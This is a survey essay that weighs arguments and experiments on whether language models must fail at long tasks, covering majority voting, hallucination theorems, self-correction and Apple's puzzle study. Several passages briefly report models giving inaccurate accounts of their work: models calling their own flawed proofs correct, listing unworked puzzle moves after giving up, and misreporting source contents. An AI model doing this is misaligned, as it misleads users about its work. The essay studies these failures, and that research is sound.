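In talks since 2023, the computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that language models are bound to go wrong in long answers. His argument assumes that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, and that no later token can bring it back. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix this.

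The formula applies equally to the steps of a long task. If a model makes an error in 1% of steps, it completes 1,000 steps correctly with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 times in 100,000. Now let it attempt each step three times and go with the majority. A step can fail only if at least two attempts are wrong, which has a probability of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03%. The whole task then succeeds about 74% of the time.

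| Attempts per step | Chance that a step fails | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.004% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 74% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 99% |

The model is no better in the last row than in the first, although it does five times as much work. The chance of success still falls exponentially with the number of steps, but so slowly that 1,000 steps reduce it only a little.

These figures hold only if the attempts are independent, meaning that a mistake in one doesn't make the same mistake more likely in another. Suppose that at each step there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model has a misconception that leads every attempt to the same wrong answer. Then it can complete 1,000 steps at most about 37% of the time, however many votes it takes. Asking a different model may not help much. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large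 Language Models* (2025), and found that when two models both answered a question on one leaderboard wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

LeCun's formula has its own questionable assumptions. Many tokens hardly matter, since an answer is no worse for using "large" instead of "big", and a model can correct an earlier mistake in its chain of thought. But the error rate can also rise as a model goes on. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models a plan and asked them only to carry it out. The models were more likely to err when the text already contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models still had this problem, but letting models write a chain of thought reduced it.

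### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies voting to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The paper reports that a model working alone goes wrong after a few hundred moves at most. Its system, MAKER, makes separate calls to the model for every move. Each prompt contains a strategy, the current positions of the disks and the previous move, but no earlier moves. The model returns the next move and the resulting positions, which the system puts into the next prompt.

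Splitting the task up in this way doesn't stop errors from compounding, as Meyerson and colleagues point out, because one wrong move is still enough to spoil the solution. It does allow the system to hold a vote on each move. It samples answers until one of them has *k* more votes than any other. If the model gives the right answer with probability *p*, and only one wrong answer competes with it, the right answer wins with probability

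*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

If the model makes one error in 1,000 samples and an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion steps, and the system completes the whole puzzle about 99.9% of the time. If the model made one error in 100 samples, the system would complete the puzzle only about a third of the time with a lead of three, but about 99% of the time with a lead of four. The required lead grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps.

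Voting would be much less useful on longer stretches of the task. At one error in 100 moves, a model producing 100 moves at a time would get them all right in only 37% of its answers. At 1,000 moves, that share falls to the 4 in 100,000 given earlier, and the system would have to sample an enormous number of answers before the right one built up a lead.

For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model not trained to produce extended chains of thought, and required a lead of three votes. MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

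They also checked whether the model's errors were independent. In two preliminary runs on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, the model never made an error on the same step twice. In the full run, however, some errors were shared. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. There were many more such steps when the system accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. MAKER therefore discarded any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. This removed some of the shared errors, though one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

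Meyerson and colleagues supplied much of the solution themselves. They divided the task into single moves and put a correct strategy in every prompt, although models usually suggest the same strategy when nobody gives them one. They also chose the required lead after estimating the error rate on steps whose correct moves they already knew. They wanted to test whether models can carry out instructions, rather than work out how to solve a problem, and they describe how to find good decompositions automatically as an open question. The experiment refutes the claim that errors must accumulate in any system built from language models, but it doesn't show that such a system can plan a million-step task for itself.

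Votes about moves in a puzzle are also unusually easy to count, because two answers match if they name the same disk and pegs. Legal arguments are harder to compare, since two paragraphs can agree in substance without sharing a sentence. Some systems have models criticise each other's answers instead of voting. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), which treats MAKER as an example of reliability through repeated sampling, leaves general debate out of its analysis because the messages in a debate can be persuasive but wrong.

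### The claim that every corrector must fail

Xu and colleagues conclude from their Theorem 3 that no model can eliminate its own hallucination. A model that could do so would eventually match every computable set of correct answers, which the theorem rules out. They apply the same argument to groups of models, since several models working together amount to one larger program. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* also argues that one model cannot eliminate another's errors, because the corrector "is itself subject to Theorem 1".

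This argument is right that correction cannot eliminate all errors. Still, an error reaches the user only if the first model makes it and the corrector misses it. The theorem guarantees that each has some errors, but it doesn't imply that those errors overlap on questions anyone asks.

Suppose the first model answers 2% of users' questions incorrectly, and the corrector misses one in twenty of those errors. If the corrector leaves correct answers alone, users get a wrong answer 0.1% of the time. The theorem applies to this corrector, and it would also apply to one that missed one error in a million. A corrector that misses some errors can still correct others, as a newspaper subeditor does with a reporter's copy.

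Xu and colleagues are more careful about this than many people who cite them. They write that prompting can't *eliminate* hallucination, with the italics in the original, but they describe prompts with worked steps as an effective way to reduce it. They also allow that a larger model may eliminate it when the correct answers can be computed in polynomial time. Long multiplication is a task of this kind.

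### Facts that appear once

Another line of theory concerns how often a model must be wrong. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a lower limit on the error rate for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which a model can't infer from other facts.

Suppose a training text contains many statements of people's birthdays, and 20% of those statements are about someone whose birthday appears only once. A statistical rule that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed in the 1940s uses this share to estimate how much of a fresh sample would be new. It predicts that about 20% of the birthday statements in further text of the same kind would be about people whose birthdays the training text never gave.

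A model is calibrated, roughly, if its probabilities match how often things occur in such text. A calibrated model must therefore state unfamiliar birthdays about 20% of the time. It cannot tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of those statements will be false. Under Kalai and Vempala's theorem, the rate of false statements is therefore at least the share of facts seen once in training, apart from small corrections.

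The argument doesn't apply to facts that appear repeatedly, or to systematic ones such as the results of sums. Kalai and Vempala say that better designs and training methods may prevent errors about both kinds. The theorem therefore explains why a model invents birthdays, but not why it would fail at arithmetic or logic.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Ofir Nachum and colleagues cover a wider range of errors by comparing writing with the simpler task of sorting true statements from false ones. Half the statements to be sorted are true, and half are chosen at random from plausible falsehoods. We can use any language model to sort them by accepting the statements to which it assigns more than a certain probability and rejecting the rest. Kalai and colleagues prove that the rate at which a model writes false statements is at least about twice its rate of sorting mistakes,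 again with some corrections. A model that sorts 10% of the statements wrongly will therefore write falsehoods at least about 20% of the time.

A model may sort statements badly because the facts are arbitrary, or because its design or training doesn't suit the question. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which its developers had trained to write a chain of thought, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. No theorem about facts seen once ruled out a correct answer, and a change in how the model worked was enough to produce it.

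### Answering "I don't know"

These lower limits apply to models that imitate their training text, but a model can also decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. It says "I don't know" more often than people usually write it, so it isn't calibrated in the theorem's sense, but nobody needs a model to make each statement as often as it appeared in the training text.

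Kalai and colleagues blame tests for discouraging models from saying "I don't know". Most tests that developers use to compare models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so on average guessing scores higher than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. If the threshold is *t*, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At a threshold of 90% that is nine points, so a guess gains points on average only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. The software verification competition that Sultan and colleagues used penalises wrong answers in a similar way.

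In a 2025 post about the research, OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. Someone who looked only at the share of correct answers would prefer the older model, even though it made nearly three times as many errors.

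A model that declines to answer too often is useless, and abstention also depends on the model being able to estimate roughly when it is likely to be wrong. But a model doesn't need to know the missing fact to abstain, so it can do so in the very cases covered by the theorem about birthdays.

### Karpowicz's auction

Even a model that had learned everything perfectly might combine its knowledge badly. Michal Karpowicz argues in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* that some requirements conflict at this stage. He models answering as an auction in which parts of the network, such as attention heads, each hold some knowledge and compete to influence the result. The requirements are that every part report its knowledge truthfully, that every part with something relevant contribute, that the answer be the best the available knowledge supports, and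 that it carry no more confidence than the parts supplied.

Suppose a model has learned that two countries were negotiating and that one wanted a trade agreement, but not how the talks ended. Asked about the outcome, it could invent an agreement that cut tariffs by 15%, which would be a complete but false answer. It could reply that it has no information, which would leave out what it has learned. Or it could report the negotiations and add that it has no information about the result. Karpowicz thinks users may find this last answer unsatisfying, although most people would surely call it the right one.

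His main theorem states that no method of combining the parts can secure everything on his list when all the parts compete over a relevant fact they share. The proof uses a result from the economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont, that a scheme that rewards people for truthful reports can't always both choose the best outcome and balance its budget. A second version of the theorem treats the parts as forecasters who assign probabilities to the next token. They conflict when they disagree about the token that actually comes next.

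Karpowicz stresses that the conflict can disappear without these conditions. He doesn't claim that it affects every model or every question. His theorems establish excess confidence, which can accompany a true statement, so they don't prove that the answer will be false.

Karpowicz's version for transformers does not require disagreement, but it depends on how one divides the network into parts and accounts for their contributions. A simple case illustrates the excess. Suppose two parts of a network each favour "yes" over "no" with a probability of 73%. A transformer adds their scores before converting them to probabilities, which gives 88%. That would be correct if the two parts had separate evidence, like witnesses who saw an event from different windows, but overconfident if they were repeating the same evidence. The calculation is the same in both cases. Karpowicz notes that redrawing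 the boundaries between the parts changes the gap without changing the model's output.

This makes it hard to argue from the result that errors can't be corrected. The result would apply to a real model only if the model's components held knowledge and competed over it in the way the theorem requires, and Karpowicz leaves experiments on this to later work. Karpowicz also makes a more practical proposal, which is to check whether outside evidence supports an answer, and proves that a program can do this under certain conditions. The check can still pass a false answer if the evidence is false, or reject a true answer that the evidence doesn't support.

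### Models that review their own answers

These theorems don't settle whether a model can find its own mistakes without being told it has made any. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again. On a sample of school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after a second. The models often changed correct answers to wrong ones.

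Huang and colleagues found that many of the systems reported to correct themselves successfully in earlier papers had used the known answers to decide when to stop. A model that tries again only when it is wrong can't spoil a correct answer, so its score can't fall. Other papers started with a poor prompt, then included instructions in the request for corrections that should have been in the original question. Huang and colleagues also compared a debate between copies of a model with a vote among independent answers. With six answers each, the vote scored 85.3% and the debate 83.2%.

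Kambhampati's group found a similar pattern in planning and graph-colouring puzzles in 2024. GPT-4's results could collapse when it criticised its own solutions, but improved a great deal when a conventional program checked them. RAINFALL, the termination prover, also relies on such a program.

Huang and colleagues were right to include "yet" in their paper's title, because a model was later trained to correct its own errors. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model to improve on its first attempt. Showing it examples of corrections wasn't enough, because sometimes the errors in the examples differed from the model's own, and sometimes the model learned to give its best answer at once and then change nothing. The researchers therefore let the model make two attempts of its own and rewarded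 it for correct answers, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one.

Before this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on competition mathematics problems fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when it made a second attempt. After the training, its accuracy rose from 60.0% to 64.4% on the second attempt. The correct answers were needed to calculate rewards during training, but the trained model corrected its errors without them. The gain of 4.4 points is modest, but it shows that the earlier failure came from the model's training and is not inherent in language models.

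Some models have also learned to reconsider their steps without being specifically rewarded for it. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, by rewarding correct final answers to problems that a program could check. Its chains of thought grew longer and began to include passages where it rechecked earlier steps. On a 2024 mathematics competition, its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It isn't clear how much of this gain came from self-correction. Zichen Liu and colleagues found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that the model already wrote such passages before this training, and that answers containing them weren't necessarily more accurate.

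Yichen Huang and Lin Yang ran a more direct test, giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad soon after their release. They had the model write a proof, check it for gaps in a separate step, and revise it until it passed the check repeatedly. They report that it solved five of the six problems this way. When the same model instead wrote 32 solutions to each problem and the best one was selected, it scored 31.6%. The same model wrote and checked the proofs, so neither a better model nor outside feedback can explain the difference.

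### Mistakes that models still overlook

How well a model reviews its work depends on how it is asked. DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025) reports that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in a single response tended to call the proof correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws in it. DeepSeek trained the verifier partly on proofs that experts had graded, then rewarded the model for assessing its own proofs honestly. The finished system used a large amount of computation to score 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students.

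In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Ken Tsui placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Models that could correct the error in the user's message often failed to correct it in their own answer. Across 14 models, the average rate of this blind spot was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the rate by 89.3%, so the models could usually correct the mistake but didn't start to. Tsui suggests this happens because the training examples people write seldom show someone making an error and correcting it.

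Prompts of this kind can't help with an error that the model has no means of recognising. If it has learned the wrong birthday for someone, rereading its answer will only confirm the mistake, and other models that learned from the same web page may give the same wrong date. Correcting such errors requires information from an outside source. Karpowicz cites a 2025 theorem by Amin Karbasi and colleagues that nobody can build a reliable hallucination detector from correct examples alone, but that it is possible if experts also supply examples labelled as false.

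## What tests of successive models show

Anyone who says that language models cannot do a task is also predicting that later models will fail at it. Critics have made several such predictions since 2020, and enough new models have appeared to check them. Models can now do many of the tasks. Some took only a larger model, while others required different training or a different way of running the model.

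### Three plus five

Bender and Koller had GPT-2 continue "Three plus five equals" five times. It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once produced dialogue that didn't answer the sum. They expected any model trained only on text to fail in the same way, because they thought that doing a sum requires interpreting its words as referring to numbers, and that text alone could not teach a model what words refer to.

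OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), reports that the largest version got about 80% of three-digit additions right when its prompt included example sums. This model's design was nearly the same as GPT-2's, but it had more than a hundred times as many weights and learned from far more text. OpenAI searched the training data for 2,000 of the test's three-digit sums and found only 17, so the model can't have copied most of its answers.

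The prediction was therefore wrong, and scale made most of the difference. One could still argue that GPT-3 doesn't know what "eight" means, but then completing sums was never a test of that.

### Long multiplication

Multiplication stayed difficult for longer. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) broke problems into graphs of small steps, such as multiplying two digits or carrying, so that they could check the steps as well as the answers. They also used logic puzzles and a task about choosing numbers from a list. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and ChatGPT 55%. Accuracy fell to nearly zero as the numbers grew towards five digits.

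They then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had been trained on, but failed on larger ones. Neither including the written steps in the training examples nor training for much longer changed this. The longer training cost $50,000 with answers alone and $40,000 with steps.

Models could reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. Dziri and colleagues found that models learned shortcuts for predicting some digits of a product without doing the whole multiplication. In 347 × 586 = 203,342, for example, the last digit depends only on the 7 and the 6, and you can guess the first digit from the size of the two numbers. When a model wrote out its steps for four-digit by two-digit problems, a size missing from its training, 82.3% of its correct answers had at least one mistake in the steps.

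They concluded that the models were matching patterns from training, and that transformers might be inherently limited at such tasks. Like LeCun's, their theoretical argument assumes that each step has a fixed chance of error and that recovery is rare. They also note that transformers have the expressive power for all the tasks tested, and that their budget didn't allow them to try more data or longer training.

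A later result shows how much accuracy in multiplication depends on training. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber trained GPT-2 Small on multiplications with written steps, then gradually removed the steps during training. The model learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing any steps. With ordinary training it couldn't get beyond four digits. GPT-2 Small is older and much smaller than the models in *Faith and Fate*, so neither scale nor a new design explains the improvement. But Deng and colleagues trained it on nine-digit problems, so the result doesn't show whether a model can multiply longer numbers than it has practised.

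Ordinary training has trouble with multiplication because the middle digits of the answer depend on many digits of the question. To get the hundreds digit of 347 × 586, you add 3 × 6, 4 × 8 and 7 × 5, which makes 85, and then add the 8 carried from the tens to get 93. You write 3 and carry 9. This digit depends on all six digits of the question. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) looked inside a model trained by Deng's method and found that it had learned these long-range connections. Gradient descent on next-token prediction alone doesn't encourage a model to learn them, but the paper gives an example of how a suitable inductive bias can help.

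*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues instead that the connections are long only because we write numbers in a line. Suppose the digits of one number run along the top of a table, those of the other run down the side, and each cell holds the product of its two digits. Then 18, 32 and 35 lie next to one another on a diagonal, and each carry goes to the neighbouring diagonal. Every step is now local, and a network with 321 weights is enough to do the multiplication.

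This is a good explanation of why the task is awkward for a transformer. It is less impressive as a solution, because whoever chose the table had already solved much of the problem, and a language model has to work with numbers as people type them. Neither paper gives any reason to think that neural networks cannot do multiplication.

### Apple's four puzzles

By 2025 companies were training models to write long chains of thought. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested how far this helped. It used four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi. In Checker Jumping, red and blue counters on a line with one gap have to change sides. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks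 World, stacks of blocks have to be rearranged. A program checked every move.

Shojaee and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller relative of it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. On small puzzles, versions of the models without long chains of thought did as well or better. On medium-sized puzzles, the long chains helped. Beyond some size, every model's accuracy fell to about zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk puzzles but failed at nine.

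As the puzzles approached the size at which a model's accuracy collapsed, the model wrote less, although it had plenty of tokens left. Accuracy collapsed at about the same size even when the prompt supplied an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping and the model only had to follow it.

The number of moves a puzzle required was a poor predictor of how hard a model would find it. Claude almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains fewer examples of River Crossing. They also think that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers" to reasoning that generalises.

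Mistakes accumulating over more moves can't fully explain the collapse. Claude solved fewer than 80% of seven-disk puzzles and almost none with eight. If it made mistakes at a constant rate per move, 80% success on the 127 moves for seven disks would imply about 64% on the 255 moves for eight. The model must have either made more mistakes per move on the larger puzzle or approached it differently.

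### Output limits and impossible crossings

A reply appeared within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the puzzles ran into limits on output. Claude Opus wrote most of the text, and according to The Decoder, a technology news site, Lawsen later said that the paper was a joke and full of errors. Its main claims are still easy to check. At roughly ten tokens per move, the answers alone would have these lengths:

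| Disks | Moves | Tokens in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

A limit of 64,000 tokens is therefore too low for a full solution with 13 disks, but not with eight. Lawsen acknowledged that most models' accuracy collapsed well before they reached the limit, and suggested that the models chose to stop.

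Lawrence Chan (2025), in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, found some evidence for this when he repeated part of the experiment. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would write that the task needed too many tokens to do by hand, give the correct algorithm, and then list wrong moves without working them out. This would explain why models wrote less on larger puzzles.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped sizes above 12 disks and responded to the objection about output limits. They report that with ten disks, the first wrong move usually comes within the first hundred or so of the 1,023. This shows that the models hadn't run out of space. But a model that stopped working through the moves carefully and produced a hasty list would also go wrong early, so the result doesn't rule out Chan's explanation. Chan describes this behaviour only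 from nine disks upwards, so the failure at eight disks, where the first error came around move 40, is still unexplained.

The objection to River Crossing was more damaging. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, and the original study had counted models as failing for not solving these versions. Shojaee and colleagues removed these sizes too, and replied that most models had already failed at three pairs.

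Replication gave mixed results. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave the Tower of Hanoi to Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked for only a few moves at a time, with each prompt starting from the position the model had reached. Each answer was short, but the model still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns struggled from four disks and often went back and forth indefinitely without making an illegal move.

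On the solvable versions of River Crossing, the same model reliably got 100 pairs across in a four-person boat. This is easier than it sounds because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, so no actor is ever separated from their agent. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a three-person boat, which few sequences of moves solve. The model had little trouble with a two-person boat, the size Apple's study had used for three pairs. The sweeping claim about River Crossing was therefore wrong for a newer model on a better test, but the claim about the Tower of Hanoi partly held.

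The remaining failure is also not a limit on every system built from language models. MAKER, which included a strategy in every prompt and took a vote on every move, completed the puzzle with 20 disks.

### Marcus's defence

Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data and tend to break down outside it. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, he took Apple's results as support for this argument. He writes that a bright and patient seven-year-old can learn the Tower of Hanoi with practice, and that Herbert Simon solved it with a program in 1957.

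He also points out that many people make mistakes with eight disks, which weakens the argument. He replies that we invented computers to do such tedious work reliably, and that artificial general intelligence should combine human adaptability with the reliability of machines. That combination is a sensible thing to want from a product, but using it to defend the claim that models don't reason changes the requirement premise. People who go wrong at eight disks can still reason, so getting all 255 moves right can't be necessary for reasoning.

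The paper's co-author Iman Mirzadeh gave Marcus a better argument. He said their case rests on the models' process being illogical, since being given the algorithm didn't help them, and doesn't depend on people being free of limits. That result would be strong evidence if finding the algorithm had been the hard part, but for the Tower of Hanoi it probably wasn't, because the models could already state the algorithm unprompted. Shojaee and colleagues tried Checker Jumping partly to answer this objection, and providing the algorithm didn't help there either. That suggests the models had trouble carrying out long procedures, whether or not they knew them.

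In an exchange reproduced in *give me a reason ing model*, Colin Fraser puts the sceptical case more bluntly: anyone who can reliably carry out a sequence of logical steps can solve the puzzle, so a model that can't solve it can't carry out such a sequence. But how reliably someone can do this depends on the length of the sequence. A person who makes an average of one mistake in 200 moves will get all 31 moves of the five-disk puzzle right about 86% of the time, and all 1,023 moves of the ten-disk puzzle right less than 1% of the time. Her failures on the longer puzzle don't show that she has stopped reasoning.

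### The ARC tests

In June 2025 Chan named ARC-AGI as probably the best-known set of simple problems that people could solve and language models still couldn't. The computer scientist François Chollet introduced the ARC tests, which are meant to depend as little as possible on knowledge. In ARC-AGI-2, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. At least two people had solved each task within two attempts.

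Chollet, Knoop and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on the paper's benchmark. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported 92.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own table of September 2026 gives GPT-6 Astra 95.0%. Within about 14 months of the first report, a later model had shown that 3.0% was not the limit of what language models can do.

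OpenAI had already trained o3 to write a chain of thought, so the introduction of written steps can't explain why later models did better. Those models may have been larger, had better training or worked longer on each task, and we can't tell from the scores how much each of these contributed.

ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model into small games without telling it the rules or the goal, allows a cleaner comparison. Software called a harness describes the state of the game to the model and passes its moves back. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on one that used OpenAI's own context management, which controls what the model keeps in view as the record of the game grows. The model was the same both times, so the 37-point gap comes from how people ran it. Anyone who saw only the lower score might have attributed all the failures to the model's reasoning.

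### Whether a code interpreter counts

Claude 3.7 Sonnet could rarely list the moves for eight disks correctly, but it could write a program that solves the puzzle for any number of disks. Lawsen asked it and several other models for a program to solve the puzzle with 15 disks, which a computer can run in under a second. Lawsen reports very high accuracy, though from too few trials to be sure.

Shojaee and colleagues didn't let the models use tools. They compare their test to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand. Software could produce the answers, but the teacher already has them and wants to know whether the student understands. They also ask how a model that can't reliably carry out a series of steps could be trusted to write complicated code.

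The exam comparison is fair for the Tower of Hanoi, because programs that solve it are common on the web. It is less fair for an unfamiliar problem, where somebody has to work out what the program should do. In asking about code, they assume that writing a program and carrying it out by hand are much the same skill, which isn't true for people. Chan says he almost certainly couldn't write out 1,023 moves without an error and would write a script instead. He asks why we should judge the language model by itself when products such as ChatGPT come with a code interpreter and web access.

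Marcus thinks a model's need for an interpreter confirms his long-standing case for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he counts Code Interpreter, the tool that lets ChatGPT run programs, as neurosymbolic. He says the same of Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code, because part of it is a large set of hand-built if-then rules with 486 branch points.

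Others think this is the wrong direction. Scientific American quotes Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on machine learning, as saying that adding a more manually crafted symbolic element "is probably a mistake". His objection follows from what he calls the bitter lesson, that general methods that use more computation have tended to beat methods that rely on knowledge built in by researchers. LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn.

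This objection applies to some hybrids more than others. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes a system by Timothy Duggan and colleagues that used nearly a hundred times less energy than the competing language-model approach. He says the system vindicates Apple's study, but also that it is a single-purpose system and that the neurosymbolic approach is only a starting point. The objection applies less to a code interpreter, which contains no knowledge of any particular puzzle. The model has to decide that a program would help and then write it.

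I think success with an interpreter refutes the claim that systems built on language models can't solve long puzzles of this kind. It doesn't show that the model could carry out the steps unaided, and Marcus is right to insist on that. But the membership premise has to be about language models as people run them, and a sceptic who limits the claim to the unaided model is no longer talking about those. It is also hard to say why a model should be allowed a chain of thought but not an interpreter, since both let it use results that a single forward pass didn't compute.

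### Failures that remain

Language models still fail at tasks that look easy. Song and colleagues (2026) surveyed these failures in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* because earlier work had mostly treated them case by case. They distinguish failures they consider intrinsic to the architecture from failures confined to particular applications, and from cases in which a small change to a question changes the answer. Only the first kind could support a claim that language models will never be able to do something, and only for models with that architecture.

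For years, small changes to a question have led language models to give wrong answers. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant remarks to school mathematics problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five and answered 185. Such remarks reduced accuracy by up to 65%.

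Every model in that study could subtract and read the question. The most likely explanation for their errors is that numbers in school problems nearly always matter, and the models had learned to use them all, a habit pupils also learn. By 2025 Chan thought that models were becoming harder to trick, but he still counted their sensitivity to wording among the better arguments for a limit. He also mentioned that they get worse over very long texts, and that o3 and Claude Opus 4 sometimes misreported the contents of a source.

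Newer models have failed too. Claude Opus 4.7 still missed some faulty programs in the tests by Bayer and colleagues, which didn't allow a chain of thought. The result shows something about what the model can do without writing out its reasoning, but little about how it would perform in normal use, because most people who check programs with a model let it reason in writing.

Chan thinks some of these weaknesses could turn out to be fundamental. To show that one is, he says, critics would need either a theorem that applies to real models or a strong trend across many of them. They would also have to explain why the weakness hasn't stopped models from getting better at writing software, and why researchers who are trying to remove it won't succeed.

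### Practised questions and hidden causes

High scores need to be interpreted as carefully as failures. A model may do well because its training included similar questions, even if it never saw the ones in the test. In 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation tested a version of o3 that OpenAI had trained on 75% of the public training tasks for the first ARC test. Those tasks are meant for practice, so using them was legitimate, but it meant that the type of puzzle in the test was not new to the model.

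Shojaee and colleagues noticed a possible sign that models had been exposed to test material in training. On the AIME, an American mathematics competition, people scored higher in 2025 than in 2024, which suggests that the newer problems were easier, but models scored lower on them. The 2024 problems had been on the web for longer. Dziri and colleagues had more direct evidence for multiplication. When GPT-3 got a new problem right, the smaller calculations within it had appeared in its training data much more often than when it got one wrong.

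The next prediction could still be right, even though earlier ones failed. The best-known deficits are ones that could be tested with questions that have clear right answers, and developers can train a model on such tasks, as Deng and colleagues did with multiplication. A weakness that nobody knows how to score, such as missing the relevant consideration in an unusual legal case, is harder to train away, and it is harder to notice that it remains.

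Some limits are permanent. In the 1960s Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a network with a single layer can't tell whether exactly one of two bits is 1. Chan lists this first among his claims about the limits of neural networks. The theorem still holds, but a second layer is enough to solve the problem, and researchers have used networks with many layers for decades.

A score alone also doesn't show why a model failed. In the dispute over Apple's puzzles, a zero could mean that the model made a mistake, that it declined to do the work, or that the puzzle had no solution. To find out which, researchers have to read the answers or change one thing at a time. When critics blamed the collapse on the random choice of tokens, Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on the Tower of Hanoi with the randomness switched off. It failed at eight disks, one disk sooner than with the randomness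 on.
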